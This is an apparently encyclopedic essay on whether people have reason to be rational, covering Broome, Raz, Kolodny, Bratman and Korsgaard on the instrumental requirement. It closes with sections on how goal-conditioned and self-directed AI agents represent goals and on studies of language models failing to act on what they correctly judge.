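Joseph Raz's argument does not need the premise that the ruler intends to stay in power. If people have reason to be coherent, the ruler has reason to give up his end, give up his belief or intend the killing. Raz holds that people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to their reasons. Intending the killing would make the ruler coherent, so he would have a reason to intend it. Raz takes this to show that people do not always have reason to satisfy requirements of rationality.

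Broome argues that a reason to do one of several things does not imply a reason to do each of them. Suppose you have good reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have a reason to eat the lunch, but the fact that death would prevent hunger does not count even slightly in favour of killing yourself.

Someone might insist that you do have a reason to kill yourself, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because so many stronger reasons count against it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes, a defender of the wide-scope account could then say that the ruler also has a reason to intend the killing, and that other reasons vastly outweigh it. So the ruler's case is no worse for Broome than the lunch case is for Raz.

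A more difficult problem arises for people who cannot give up their ends. Kieran Setiya, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan, imagines someone who intends to smoke, believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so and is psychologically unable to change either attitude. Applied to the ruler, the argument is:

1. The ruler ought to give up his end, give up his belief or intend the killing.
2. He cannot give up his end or his belief.
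3. So he can do what he ought to do only by intending the killing.
4. If someone ought to do something, and can do it only by taking a certain means, then he ought to take that means.
5. So the ruler ought to intend the killing.

The fourth step is a principle about how "ought" transmits from ends to means. If we replace "ought" with "has a reason" throughout, the conclusion is that the ruler has some reason to intend the killing, which many people will also reject.

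Greenspan responds that nobody could have an intention that he is psychologically unable to change. This may be plausible for the smoker, whose compulsion we might not call an intention. It is less plausible for the ruler, who may plan for years to stay in power, and adjust those plans intelligently, while being too obsessed to consider giving it up.

Bratman replies differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and incoherent people do not govern themselves. But a ruler who cannot revise his end cannot govern himself where power is concerned. He therefore has no reason to be coherent about power, so coherence gives him no reason to kill. Bratman concedes that the ruler would still be irrational if he were incoherent, so he accepts that people sometimes have no reason to satisfy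 a requirement of rationality.

Brunero answered Bratman in 2010 by describing someone who cannot revise his end but does not know this. After careful thought, he decides to keep the end and intend the means. He seems to be governing himself, so on Bratman's view he has reason to be coherent, and this reason transmits to the means. If the ruler deliberated like this, he has a reason to intend the killing after all. Bratman could deny that the ruler is governing himself, but he would have to explain why the ruler's inability to revise his end matters when it played no part in his deliberation.

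Setiya concludes that we should understand the instrumental requirement as a requirement on beliefs, because reasons for belief do not transmit from ends to means. On this view, people who intend to do something believe they will do it. So the student believes that she will pass and that she will pass only if she studies, but she does not believe that she will study. *The Normativity of Rationality* cites a counterexample from Bratman. A man intends to stop at the bookshop on his way home, but he knows he goes into "auto-pilot" on his bicycle, so he does not believe he will stop. He would still be irrational if he did not intend to take the route that passes the shop.

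A more promising response is to question the fourth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but is very unlikely to write the review if he accepts. It may be better for him to decline so that someone else can do it, and some philosophers conclude that he ought not to accept. If they are right, "ought" does not always transmit to necessary means. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that they must say that Procrastinate ought both to write the review and to decline the commission, although he cannot do both.

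Another case counts against the weaker principle about reasons. Suppose you have reason to improve your college's policies, but this requires a unanimous vote, and an old don will never agree to any change. You can improve the policies only by killing him. It is hard to believe that this gives you any reason at all to kill him. If reasons do not transmit from end to means in this case, a reason to be coherent need not give the ruler a reason to intend a murder.

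We can also reject the first step. If the ruler can become coherent only by intending a murder, he has a very strong reason to remain incoherent, so it is false that he ought to be coherent. Way likewise concedes that rationality can require things that people ought not to do. He still holds that the instrumental principle governs combinations of attitudes, but he explains what rationality requires by what people ought to do *relative to their beliefs*. Broome's later account also allows this answer, because he no longer assumes that people ought to do what rationality requires. If he is right that they always have some reason to do it, he must still deny that this reason transmits to the murder, but the case of the don suggests that he can.

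The problem of unalterable ends is therefore serious for Broome's earlier view that the ruler always ought to be coherent. It is much less serious for the claim that he is irrational if he is incoherent.

### An agent that drops every end

Like Korsgaard's formal hypothetical imperative, the wide-scope requirement applies to all agents, whether or not they have ends. In four of the table's eight rows, the student does not intend to pass, and she satisfies the requirement in all four.

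Korsgaard's principle does not apply to Martin, who gave up his marathon when it rained, because he was never committed to running it. Broome's requirement applies to him whether or not he was committed, but he always satisfies it by dropping his ends. An AI system that abandoned each of its goals at the first obstacle would satisfy it in the same way, if such a system has intentions at all.

Martin escapes criticism because the instrumental requirement concerns only a person's attitudes at one time. In *Précis*, Broome also proposes a requirement on intentions over time. Rationality requires people not to drop an intention without reconsidering it. If Martin's intention vanished when the alarm rang, he violated this requirement. But he may have listened to the rain for ten seconds and decided that he would rather stay in bed. In that case he did reconsider, though briefly, and he could give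 up the marathon without violating Broome's requirement. Del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, finds Broome's account of requirements at a single time compelling, but thinks that his approach to requirements over time rests on questionable assumptions.

Basing principles may give us more to say against Martin. If he gave up the marathon only because he noticed that he was not going to train, he was irresolute in the way Schroeder's objection points out. But Martin can reply that he gave it up because running in the rain is unpleasant, which does count against running.

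## Kolodny's doubt that there is any reason to be coherent

Broome thinks the student with the exam has a reason to make her attitudes coherent, although he cannot prove it. Niko Kolodny thinks she has no such reason. She may have good reasons to study or to withdraw from the exam, but he thinks the fact that she would end up coherent is not a further reason to do either.

Kolodny and Broome both distinguish being rational from doing what one has reason to do, but Kolodny rejects Broome's wide-scope account of the central requirements of rationality. He argues that some of them have narrow scope, so that rationality can require a person who has one attitude to form another particular one. Broome prevents bootstrapping by widening the scope of the requirement, whereas Kolodny does so by denying that people have reason to do something just because rationality requires it.

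### States and processes

Fink asks whether rationality requires people to be in particular states or to undergo particular processes. A state here is having or lacking an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, and a process is forming, keeping or dropping one. We could check whether the student meets a requirement on states by listing what she intends and believes at eight o'clock tonight. To check a requirement on processes, we would also have to know what she did next and on what grounds.

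In 2007 Kolodny suggested that he and Broome disagreed because Broome had been discussing states while he had been discussing processes. Kolodny thinks the debate about scope is sterile if requirements govern states, because the wide-scope and narrow-scope versions then differ only over whether a student who withdraws from the exam meets the requirement or is exempt from it. But scope would still matter if people had reason to do whatever rationality requires of them, because the narrow-scope version would then allow bootstrapping.

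The difference between wide and narrow scope is easier to see in processes of reasoning. Schroeder's rationaliser gives up his belief about what he ought to do because he does not intend to do it. Kolodny thinks rationality requires him to reason from the belief to the intention instead, which makes the requirement narrow in scope.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she must intend to do so. If people always had reason to do what rationality requires, Ava would have acquired a reason to wipe out humanity just by adopting a crazy belief. Kolodny concludes that people do not always have reason to do what rationality requires.

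This argument is not decisive, because Ava could also re-examine her grounds for the belief, find them worthless and give it up. Way's reply to Schroeder applies here too. It is irrational to drop a belief on bad grounds, but Ava would have good grounds for dropping hers. If she can respond this way, rationality does not require her to form the intention. The argument is even weaker for means and ends, since the student may rationally withdraw from the exam when she sees how much work it would take.

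Kolodny also thinks that only process requirements can guide people's responses, and that a full list of them would leave state requirements with nothing to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that evidence gives people reasons to be in a state, that of believing something, and that these reasons guide them well enough. Some failures do lie in the process, but the student can be incoherent without having reasoned badly. In wishful thinking, by contrast, the wish, the belief and the combination of the two may all be fine, and the fault lies in forming the belief because of the wish.

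None of these criticisms gives the student a reason to be coherent, though. Kolodny argues separately that the student has no such reason, because nobody has been able to say what it would be.

### Why be rational?

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny asks what reason we have to be rational. The question makes sense if being rational means being coherent. It would be pointless if being rational meant responding to one's reasons, because nobody needs a further reason to do what she has reason to do. An answer would have to give everyone who is incoherent, whatever their ends, a reason to be coherent *as such*. A reason to study is not enough, since it would be a reason to study even if the student's attitudes were already coherent.

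Even if coherent people get more done, that gives the student at most a reason to be disposed to be coherent, and a reason to have a disposition is not a reason to act on it every time. A salesman may have good reason to be someone who always answers his phone, but no reason to answer it during a funeral. Kolodny also doubts that the disposition makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, because an incoherent person can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the ruler would if he decided to commit the murder.

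Some philosophers try to derive a reason to be coherent from something they think people always have reason to want. Korsgaard argues that incoherence threatens the student's existence as an agent, but her argument does not cover a single evening at the cinema. Carl Mildenberger appeals instead to being interpretable by others. Such proposals succeed only if coherence contributes to the further good on every occasion and people always have reason to pursue that good. Interpretability seems to fail both conditions. The student's friends can easily understand why she is at the cinema, and a spy may have every reason to baffle the people around her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing proposal has clearly met both conditions.

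Nicholas Southwood argued in 2008 that coherence needs no justification of this kind. On his view, people have a basic reason to avoid any combination of attitudes that rationality prohibits. Defenders of this approach often invoke H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that it is a mistake to look for a reason to be moral outside morality itself. Kolodny thinks pursuing coherence for its own sake would be fetishistic. A ruler who gave up his murder plan only to make his attitudes fit together would have missed what was wrong with the plan. Brunero adds that reasons to be coherent are not self-evident in the way Prichard thought moral duties were.

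Any reason to be coherent would also be unlike ordinary reasons for belief and intention. Reasons for a belief show that it is likely to be true, whereas reasons for an intention concern what would be worth doing. The student can become coherent by changing either her belief or her intentions, so a reason to be coherent would have to bear on both. Yet it would not help show that the belief is true or that the exam is worth taking. Philosophers call such considerations reasons of the wrong kind. A standard example is a bribe for believing that the earth is flat, which is no evidence that it is flat. Many philosophers deny that these are reasons for belief at all, and those who accept them usually agree that they do not affect whether a belief is rational.

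When the student decides what to do tonight, she thinks about the exam and the film. It is hard to see how the thought that a choice would make her attitudes coherent could properly affect her decision. Even if it did count for something, other reasons could outweigh it, so it would not explain why she violates a requirement *every* time she is incoherent. This does not prove that there is no reason to be coherent, but Kolodny can fairly ask anyone who believes there is one to say what it is.

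### Where the pressure comes from

If coherence gives people no reasons, Kolodny has to explain why being called irrational has any force. His answer, the transparency account, is that rationality requires someone to have an attitude when she believes she has conclusive reason to have it. Suppose the student believes she has conclusive reason to study, and a friend tells her it would be irrational not to. The friend is drawing her attention to what she already believes about her reasons, not giving her another one. Because she takes those reasons to be real, she feels that she has to respond.

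But her belief may be false. Ava has no reason at all to kill everyone, yet she would feel the same pressure if someone pointed out that she was not acting on her convictions. Kolodny therefore says that rational requirements only appear to be normative.

The account applies less directly to means and ends, because the student in the original example need not have any opinion about what she has conclusive reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extra step that Kolodny could take. The student can tell that her attitudes do not fit together and that one of them has to change, so she ought to form a view about which one. Rationality then requires her to follow that view. If she decides that the exam matters, she has to intend to study, and if she decides that it doesn't, she has to withdraw. This step lets Kolodny allow her most of the freedom that Broome's requirement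 does, without assuming that she has a reason to be coherent.

*Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the transparency account fails and proposes a view on which rationality has a genuine normative role. One difficulty for the transparency account is that people also take rationality seriously when they advise or criticise others. The student's beliefs about her reasons may explain why the charge of irrationality troubles her, but not why her friend thinks it worth making. Another difficulty is that people can be incoherent without having any beliefs about their reasons, as the student was before she took the extra step.

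Some philosophers, including Way and Schroeder, try to avoid this second difficulty by appealing to apparent reasons, which are usually understood as the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes her house is on fire has an apparent reason to leave, whether or not she thinks about reasons. This appeal helps less with the student. Even if everything she believes is true, she does not have conclusive reason to study, because the exam is optional. Yet she would still be incoherent if she kept her end and did not intend the means.

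### Raz on reasons that do not depend on ends

If neither coherence nor adopting an end gives people reasons, the student's reason to study must have another source. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that this source is the value of what she could achieve by studying. He begins with two thoughts that seem to conflict. People cannot create reasons by adopting evil ends, yet someone who fails to take the means to an evil end is irrational in the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a good one.

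Raz defends what he calls the facilitative principle. If a person has a reason to do something, and no other reason defeats it, she has reason to follow any one of the plans that would help her do it. Someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive there or take the train, but not to do both. This holds whether or not she has made getting to Oxford one of her ends.

Raz's example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child in her care but is interested only in her career. Feeding the child is not among her ends, except when his crying disturbs her or she fears prosecution. She obviously has a reason to feed him, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. Her reason to buy food cannot come from having willed the end of feeding him, because she has not willed it.

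This explains why the student had a reason to study as soon as passing was worth her while, even before she decided to take the exam, and why Jo never had a reason to fetch the cleaver. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with Jo's intending the murder and not the means. Raz can say only that Jo's rational capacities are not working well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we also have standards for well-functioning eyesight, but calling someone irrational, unlike saying that she sees poorly, seems to demand a response from her. Raz could answer that the demand comes from her other reasons. The student's reasons to pass call for a response. Jo's reasons call for giving up the murder, and it is not obvious that anything more is called for.

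Raz and Kolodny agree that people have no reason to be coherent as such. They disagree about whether incoherence always involves some other mistake. Raz denies that someone with inconsistent beliefs must have a particular belief that she ought to give up. Paradoxes such as that of the heap support him. It seems true that a million grains of sand make a heap, that one grain does not, and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. These claims are inconsistent, but a person who notices this may not know which to reject.

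### A mistake somewhere else

Kolodny thinks that an incoherent person always goes wrong in some ordinary way. She has an attitude, or a pattern of attitudes, that she ought not to have, or she lacks one that she ought to have, and which of these is true depends on her reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter has developed this idea into an account of incoherence, on which a person's attitudes are incoherent when, whatever her situation, at least one of them is certain to lack support from her reasons.

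The account works well for someone who believes both that the exam is tomorrow and that it is not. Her evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so she holds at least one without adequate support. The account also works for the madman who intends to start a nuclear war but does not intend to press the button, since he ought not to intend the war.

It is harder to show that every case of means-end incoherence is like this. Suppose a shopper needs a can of beans and finds two equally good ones on the shelf. She intends to take the left can and believes that she will get it only if she intends to reach with her left hand, but she does not intend to reach with that hand. Her intention to take the left can is permissible, and her belief is true. She does not need to reach with her left hand, because she could just as well take the other can with her right. She is incoherent, yet each of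 her attitudes seems to be in order. The same is true of the student if the exam is optional.

Kolodny suggested in 2011 that adopting an aim can change a person's reasons, and Errol Lord has made a similar proposal. On this view, when the shopper settles on the left-hand can, her decision changes her reasons so that she now ought to reach for it. This need not allow the worst kind of bootstrapping, because Kolodny can say that a decision has this effect only when it is between options that were already permissible. Jo's decision would then not change what she ought to do.

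But a mere decision probably doesn't have even this much influence. Raz discusses someone choosing between two equally good films. If she intends to see one and then buys a ticket for the other, she has reason to change her mind, because the ticket is useful and gives her a better case for seeing that film. A shopper who has merely picked a can has gained nothing that she would lose by picking the other one.

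Kiesewetter's reply is that keeping an intention one will not carry out tends to waste resources. The student who still intends to pass will keep checking her progress and leaving time free for the exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument along these lines, which applies to her as follows:

1. The student does not intend to study, so she ought to believe that she does not.
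2. She also ought to believe that she will pass only if she intends to study.
3. So she ought to believe that she will not pass.
4. As long as this is what she ought to believe, she has no reason to intend to pass, because the intention is pointless.
5. She has some reason not to intend to pass, because having the intention is costly.
6. So she has more reason to have neither intention than to intend to pass without intending to study.

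The argument implies only that there is always something better than her present combination, so it can cover ends that are merely permissible. It does not imply that she ought to withdraw, since it might be best for her to intend both to pass and to study.

The first step of Kiesewetter's account fails for people like Brunero's Alice, who does not notice that she has formed no intention to study, unless Alice ought to have noticed. The account's appeal to the attention an intention takes up is a more serious weakness. Suppose that intending to pass cheers the student up and helps her sleep, and that this is worth more to her than the attention it takes. She then has better reason to keep the intention than to drop it, even if she is never going to study, and she is still incoherent. Kiesewetter might reply that these benefits are reasons of the wrong kind, since they do not make passing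 any more worthwhile. But the attention the intention takes up does not make passing any less worthwhile either, so if it counts as a reason to drop the intention, the benefits should count as reasons to keep it. The account probably covers most incoherent people, but it was supposed to cover all of them.

### The poisoned coffee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that poses a different difficulty for Kolodny. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it, but she does not intend to poison it. She knows that she ought to give up the murder. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has acted against her reasons and her own judgement about them, yet she seems to have satisfied *some* requirement that she was violating before.

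Kolodny can explain what was wrong with her at the start, which was that she intended a murder. But she still intends it, so this does not explain what has improved. The transparency account does not help, because she adopts a different attitude from the one she believes she has conclusive reason to adopt.

Someone might reply that the woman has done part of what she ought to do, because she cannot have all the attitudes she ought to have without being coherent, and now she is coherent. Similarly, if a man ought to post a letter, it seems to follow that he ought to post it or burn it, and he does at least that by burning it. But by this reasoning, the woman could also have satisfied a requirement by doing nothing. If she ought to give up the murder, it equally follows that she ought either to give it up or to remain incoherent.

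Brunero describes the change better. While the woman is incoherent, either her belief about the coffee is false or she will not carry out her plan. Once she intends the poisoning, the belief can be true and the plan can succeed. This improves the plan, but nobody has reason to welcome the improvement. The example therefore supports the view that there is a standard of coherence, which people can meet in pursuing any end, but it doesn't support the further claim that the woman had a reason to meet it, which is the claim Kolodny doubts.

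### Self-governance and deliberation

Bratman's appeal to self-governance is one attempt to identify a reason to be coherent. It has an advantage over Korsgaard's argument about the agent who is always derailed, because it applies to a single lapse. If coherence is part of self-governance, the student fails to govern herself tonight, however well she does on other evenings.

The proposal does well on the first of the two tests. A student who is set on passing but will not do what passing requires has not settled where she stands, and it is natural to say that she is not in charge of what she does. It is less clear that people always have reason to govern themselves. Bratman makes an exception for those who cannot revise their ends. And if the ruler can revise his, it is hard to see what is good about his governing himself in carrying out a plan to murder someone. Bratman could say that self-governance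 has some value even then, and that the reasons against murder vastly outweigh it. People who value autonomy very highly may agree. But this claim needs a defence, and without one Bratman has identified only a reason that many people have much of the time.

Alex Worsnip proposed in 2021 that incoherence gives people reasons about how to deliberate. The student has reason to rule out the combination of intending to pass, believing that she must intend to study, and not intending to study, rather than weigh it against the alternatives. Because this is a reason about how to deliberate, Worsnip does not have to find a single reason that bears on both beliefs and intentions. His proposal also gives the woman in the office no reason to poison the coffee. She has reason to rule out the incoherent combination, and her other reasons should then lead her to give up the murder.

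Worsnip says there are such reasons because it is simply fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence. Kolodny could object as he does to Southwood, by denying that coherence matters for its own sake. Worsnip's answer is more believable, because it is hard to imagine someone making plans and treating an obviously incoherent plan as one more option. But the student may buy a cinema ticket tonight without deliberating or even thinking about the exam. She would then not have mishandled any deliberation, and Worsnip would have to say that she should have deliberated.

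### Korsgaard's reply to Broome and Kolodny

Korsgaard replied to both Broome and Kolodny in *The Activity of Reason* (2009), arguing that people really ought to do what rationality requires. English (2011) reconstructs her argument in *Korsgaard on Reason and The Normativity of Rationality*. People are aware of the considerations that seem to them to favour a belief or an action, so they can step back and ask whether to accept them. In answering, they apply rational principles to try to form a unified conception of the world and to make themselves into unified subjects. Reasoning is this activity, so anyone who reasons is already committed to the principles that define it.

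Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off. Korsgaard thinks we can properly tell her that she ought to believe the match is off. This is "a reminder of the normative commitments" that believing something involves. Kolodny takes such a reminder to be about the reasons the person thinks she has, while Korsgaard takes it to be about what the person has committed herself to by making up her mind. On Korsgaard's view, it can therefore apply to a student who has no opinion about her reasons.

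In *Forms of Rational Agency*, Lavin (2017) reports that Korsgaard also rejects wide-scope formulations of the basic norms of practical rationality, because she thinks they would not be genuinely practical. He finds it less clear whether she would accept narrow-scope ones. Her complaint partly resembles Kolodny's. A wide-scope requirement leaves open which attitude the student should change, but someone deciding what to do needs a principle she can use to get from her end to the means.

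English argues that Korsgaard does not escape bootstrapping. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. By Korsgaard's reasoning, he ought to believe that he can fly. She could answer that he ought to believe this only as long as he stands by his other beliefs, which he is free to give up. But then her "ought" expresses what he is committed to without implying that he has any reason to believe it, and Kolodny can accept that. English also objects that, on Korsgaard's account, people accept reasons for belief because they are committed to principles, when they should accept them because they see the belief as true.

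His other main objection concerns Korsgaard's own test for whether a principle is normative, which is whether we can answer someone who asks why she should follow it. Anyone who asks why she should be rational is already reasoning, and so relies on rational principles. English concludes that Korsgaard's answer is either trivial or leads to a regress. This seems too harsh, but the reply from inescapability does little to answer the student, who relies on the instrumental principle most of the time and wants to know what reason she has to follow it tonight.

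Korsgaard's best answer is still that the student decided to pass the exam. Kolodny can agree that the student made a commitment and ask what reason she has to keep it. Unlike someone who has promised to return a book, she can release herself from her commitment whenever she likes. Korsgaard would say that until the student does so, her commitment needs no further reason. Kolodny thinks it does, because people can commit themselves to things that are not worth doing.

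### Which agents the explanations cover

Broome's requirement applies to any agent that has intentions and beliefs about means. The explanations of why incoherence matters, or seems to matter, apply to fewer agents. For example, a four-year-old might be set on reaching a biscuit tin and see that she will have to fetch a chair, but not intend to fetch it. If she is too young to have beliefs about reasons, then on Kolodny's transparency account rationality requires nothing of her, and she cannot feel the pressure he describes.

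On Bratman's view, the child needs to be able to govern herself. His exception for people who cannot revise their ends suggests that this includes being able to reconsider whether to pursue the biscuits. Korsgaard's view is more demanding. The child must be capable of self-legislation, which means stepping back from the attraction of the biscuits and deciding what to do on a principle she gives herself. A child may acquire these capacities gradually, and at different ages. An AI system might have intentions and beliefs about means without any of these capacities. It could then violate Broome's requirement, but neither Bratman nor Korsgaard would have shown that it had a reason to comply.

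## How AI agents that choose goals represent and pursue them

Whether Broome's requirement applies to an AI system depends on what in the system, if anything, is an intention or a belief about means. Engineers use "goal" for things as different as a list of numbers fed into a program and an instruction written in English, and neither is obviously an end the agent has set itself.

### Goals as inputs

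In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Ordinarily the reward marks a single task, such as winning at chess. A goal-conditioned agent can learn many tasks because the goal is one of its inputs. Suppose a simulated robot stands in a corridor with a kitchen to its left and a library to its right. A single attempt, or episode, goes like this:

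1. The goal g enters the program as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the kitchen.
2. The program also receives the current situation s, which here is the robot's position.
3. The policy, usually a neural network, computes π(a | s, g), the probability of taking each action a in situation s given goal g.
4. The robot takes an action according to these probabilities. Its situation changes, and the policy computes new probabilities with the same g.
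5. The reward R(s, g) is 1 if the robot has reached g and 0 if it has not.
6. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward it can expect, averaged over all the goals.

From the same spot in the corridor, a trained policy might step left with probability 0.95 when the goal g is the kitchen and 0.05 when g is the library. The goal therefore affects what the robot does, and stays the same until the episode ends.

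The policy need not contain any belief about means. If the only way into the kitchen is through a swing door, training will make the robot likely to head for the door, but the network may not represent that the door is the *only* way in. If the robot then turns away from the door, it has acted badly, but its failure is more like a clumsy archer's than like the student's when she goes to the cinema.

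### The autotelic loop

In the most studied examples, someone outside the agent supplies the goal g. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) discuss agents that choose their own goals in environments that offer no reward, in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the word "autotelic" to the Greek for "self" and "end", and applies it to agents that generate both their goals and the signals they learn from. According to *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), such an agent has a goal-conditioned policy, a reward function for its goals, and a distribution from which it draws a goal at the start of each training episode.

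The agent repeatedly generates candidate goals, selects one, pursues it for an episode, and updates its policy and its record of successes. One common way to select a goal is by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently changed.

Suppose a robot arm has three candidate goals, one of which is impossible because it involves moving a block that is glued to the table. The program measures learning progress on each goal by comparing the arm's last ten attempts with the ten before. It chooses a goal with probability proportional to learning progress 80% of the time, and at random the other 20%.

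| Goal | Earlier successes | Latest successes | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.1 | 4/15 |
| Stack two blocks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 | 10/15 |
| Lift the glued block | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1/15 |

The probability of choosing stacking is 0.8 × (0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × (1 ÷ 3) = 2/3, so the arm will probably practise stacking next. If it succeeds, the training algorithm will make the successful movements more likely.

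Eventually the arm may stack the blocks ten times out of ten in both sets of attempts. Its learning progress on stacking is then zero, so the program stops favouring that goal just as the arm becomes good at it. This is sensible if the purpose is to acquire many skills. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the way children avoid spending too long on goals that are too easy or too hard. But learning progress measures how fast the success rate is changing, not whether a stack of blocks is worth having. The designer, not the arm, decided to use this measure and to leave 20% to chance.

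### Relabelling failures as successes

Goal-conditioned agents learn slowly when they rarely succeed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of binary digits. The agent flips one digit at a time and earns credit only when the whole row matches a target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will almost never match the target and will have no successes to learn from.

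"Hindsight Experience Replay" describes an algorithm that stores each episode again with a different goal. Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a block to point A but pushes it to point B. The original record gives these movements no reward. The algorithm adds a copy with B as the goal and recalculates the reward, so the copy counts as a success. From the copy, the arm learns something about how to push blocks to B, which helps it learn to push them to other places, including A. In a task with rows of digits, a standard algorithm could manage rows of up to 13 digits, and the same algorithm with these copies could manage 50.

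Recording B as the arm's goal because it pushed the block to B may look like the empiricist view that Korsgaard rejects, on which Howard's end must have been to avoid the injections because he refused them. If the arm's actions really determined its goal in this way, it could never fail to achieve its goal.

But relabelling changes the training data, not the goal the arm had while it was acting. The goal was A throughout the episode, the policy chose every movement given A, and the episode is still a failure in the original record. Similarly, a tourist who sets out for the station and ends up at the cathedral may write down the route for a future visit, but she has still failed to reach the station.

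The arm can fail to reach its goal, but this is not enough to meet Korsgaard's condition that it must be possible to violate a principle. Missing a target through lack of skill does not violate the instrumental principle.

### Language models that set themselves tasks

Some researchers train language models on tasks that the models make up. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model propose and solve short programming problems. For example, it might write a program and an input, then have to predict the output. Ordinary software ran the program to check the answer. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them.

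Each system has a formula for scoring proposed tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, a task scores zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise scores one minus the solver's success rate. A task that the solver gets right one time in eight scores 0.875, and one that it gets right half the time scores 0.5. The *R-Zero* formula gives the highest score to tasks on which half of the solver's answers match its most common answer. A task on which only one in eight match scores 0.25.

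The models write the tasks, and their abilities affect which tasks score well, but the researchers chose the scoring formulas and the models cannot revise them. If a model in *Absolute Zero* proposed an easy problem because the answer would be useful to someone, the problem would score zero. Sigaud and colleagues want people to be able to influence an agent's choices by teaching it, which could change how it represents goals or how it selects them. This would give people other than the designers a say in the standard for choosing goals, but it would not by itself let the agent assess that standard.

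Most AI agents in use are less independent than this. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that a request, a schedule or some other outside event usually starts them. But they choose many intermediate goals, such as fixing one file to repair a program. We can therefore ask whether they take the steps they identify as necessary and whether they keep to the goals people assign them.

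### Stating the right step and not taking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized language model, on 64 problems of 50 button presses each. In each, the model had to earn as much as it could without knowing the buttons' average payoffs. The researchers asked it to write out a standard algorithm, calculate a score for each button and press the one with the highest score. The algorithm scores each button by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus if the model has rarely tried it.

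The agent identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The researchers call this the "knowing-doing gap".

The model resembles the student who has an exam but does not intend to study. However, there is evidence that the gap between what a model knows how to do and what it does is often a malfunction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out themselves, and notes that the problem goes away if a separate program runs the algorithm. A calculator would similarly help someone who understands long division but loses track of the digits, though it would not make the student with the exam intend to study.

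Reasoning before acting can also reduce the gap between what a model judges and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two versions of the model Qwen3-235B on tasks that required an outside tool. The version without extended reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

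Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked inside four small models for a gap between recognising that a tool is needed and using it. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the models' use of a calculator did not match their need for one in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. The researchers could often decode from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool, and they traced most of the mismatches to the step from recognising the need to acting on it.

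However, these figures do not measure incoherence. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate of 41.7% came mostly from using the calculator when it did not need to, which wastes time but isn't incoherent. Llama-3.2-3B is a better candidate for incoherence, since it failed to use a calculator it needed on 39.0% of the questions. Even so, information that researchers can decode from a network may not affect what the network does, and if it doesn't, it is doubtful that the information is a belief.

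*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines both what a model reports and its internal activity. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, yet chose to move that way. But the researchers obtained these reports by querying the model separately from the decision, so it may not have been using the information about the wall when it chose its move. In that case, if Lee is right that requirements of coherence apply only to attitudes that someone is currently using, the model violated none of them.

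Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested more capable models over a longer period. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock orders for 26 simulated weeks and had to write down its reasoning every week. It had to infer problems such as port congestion and rising demand from weekly figures. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of these problems. Yet in the scenarios with the most prolonged trouble, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the model had diagnosed the problem correctly.

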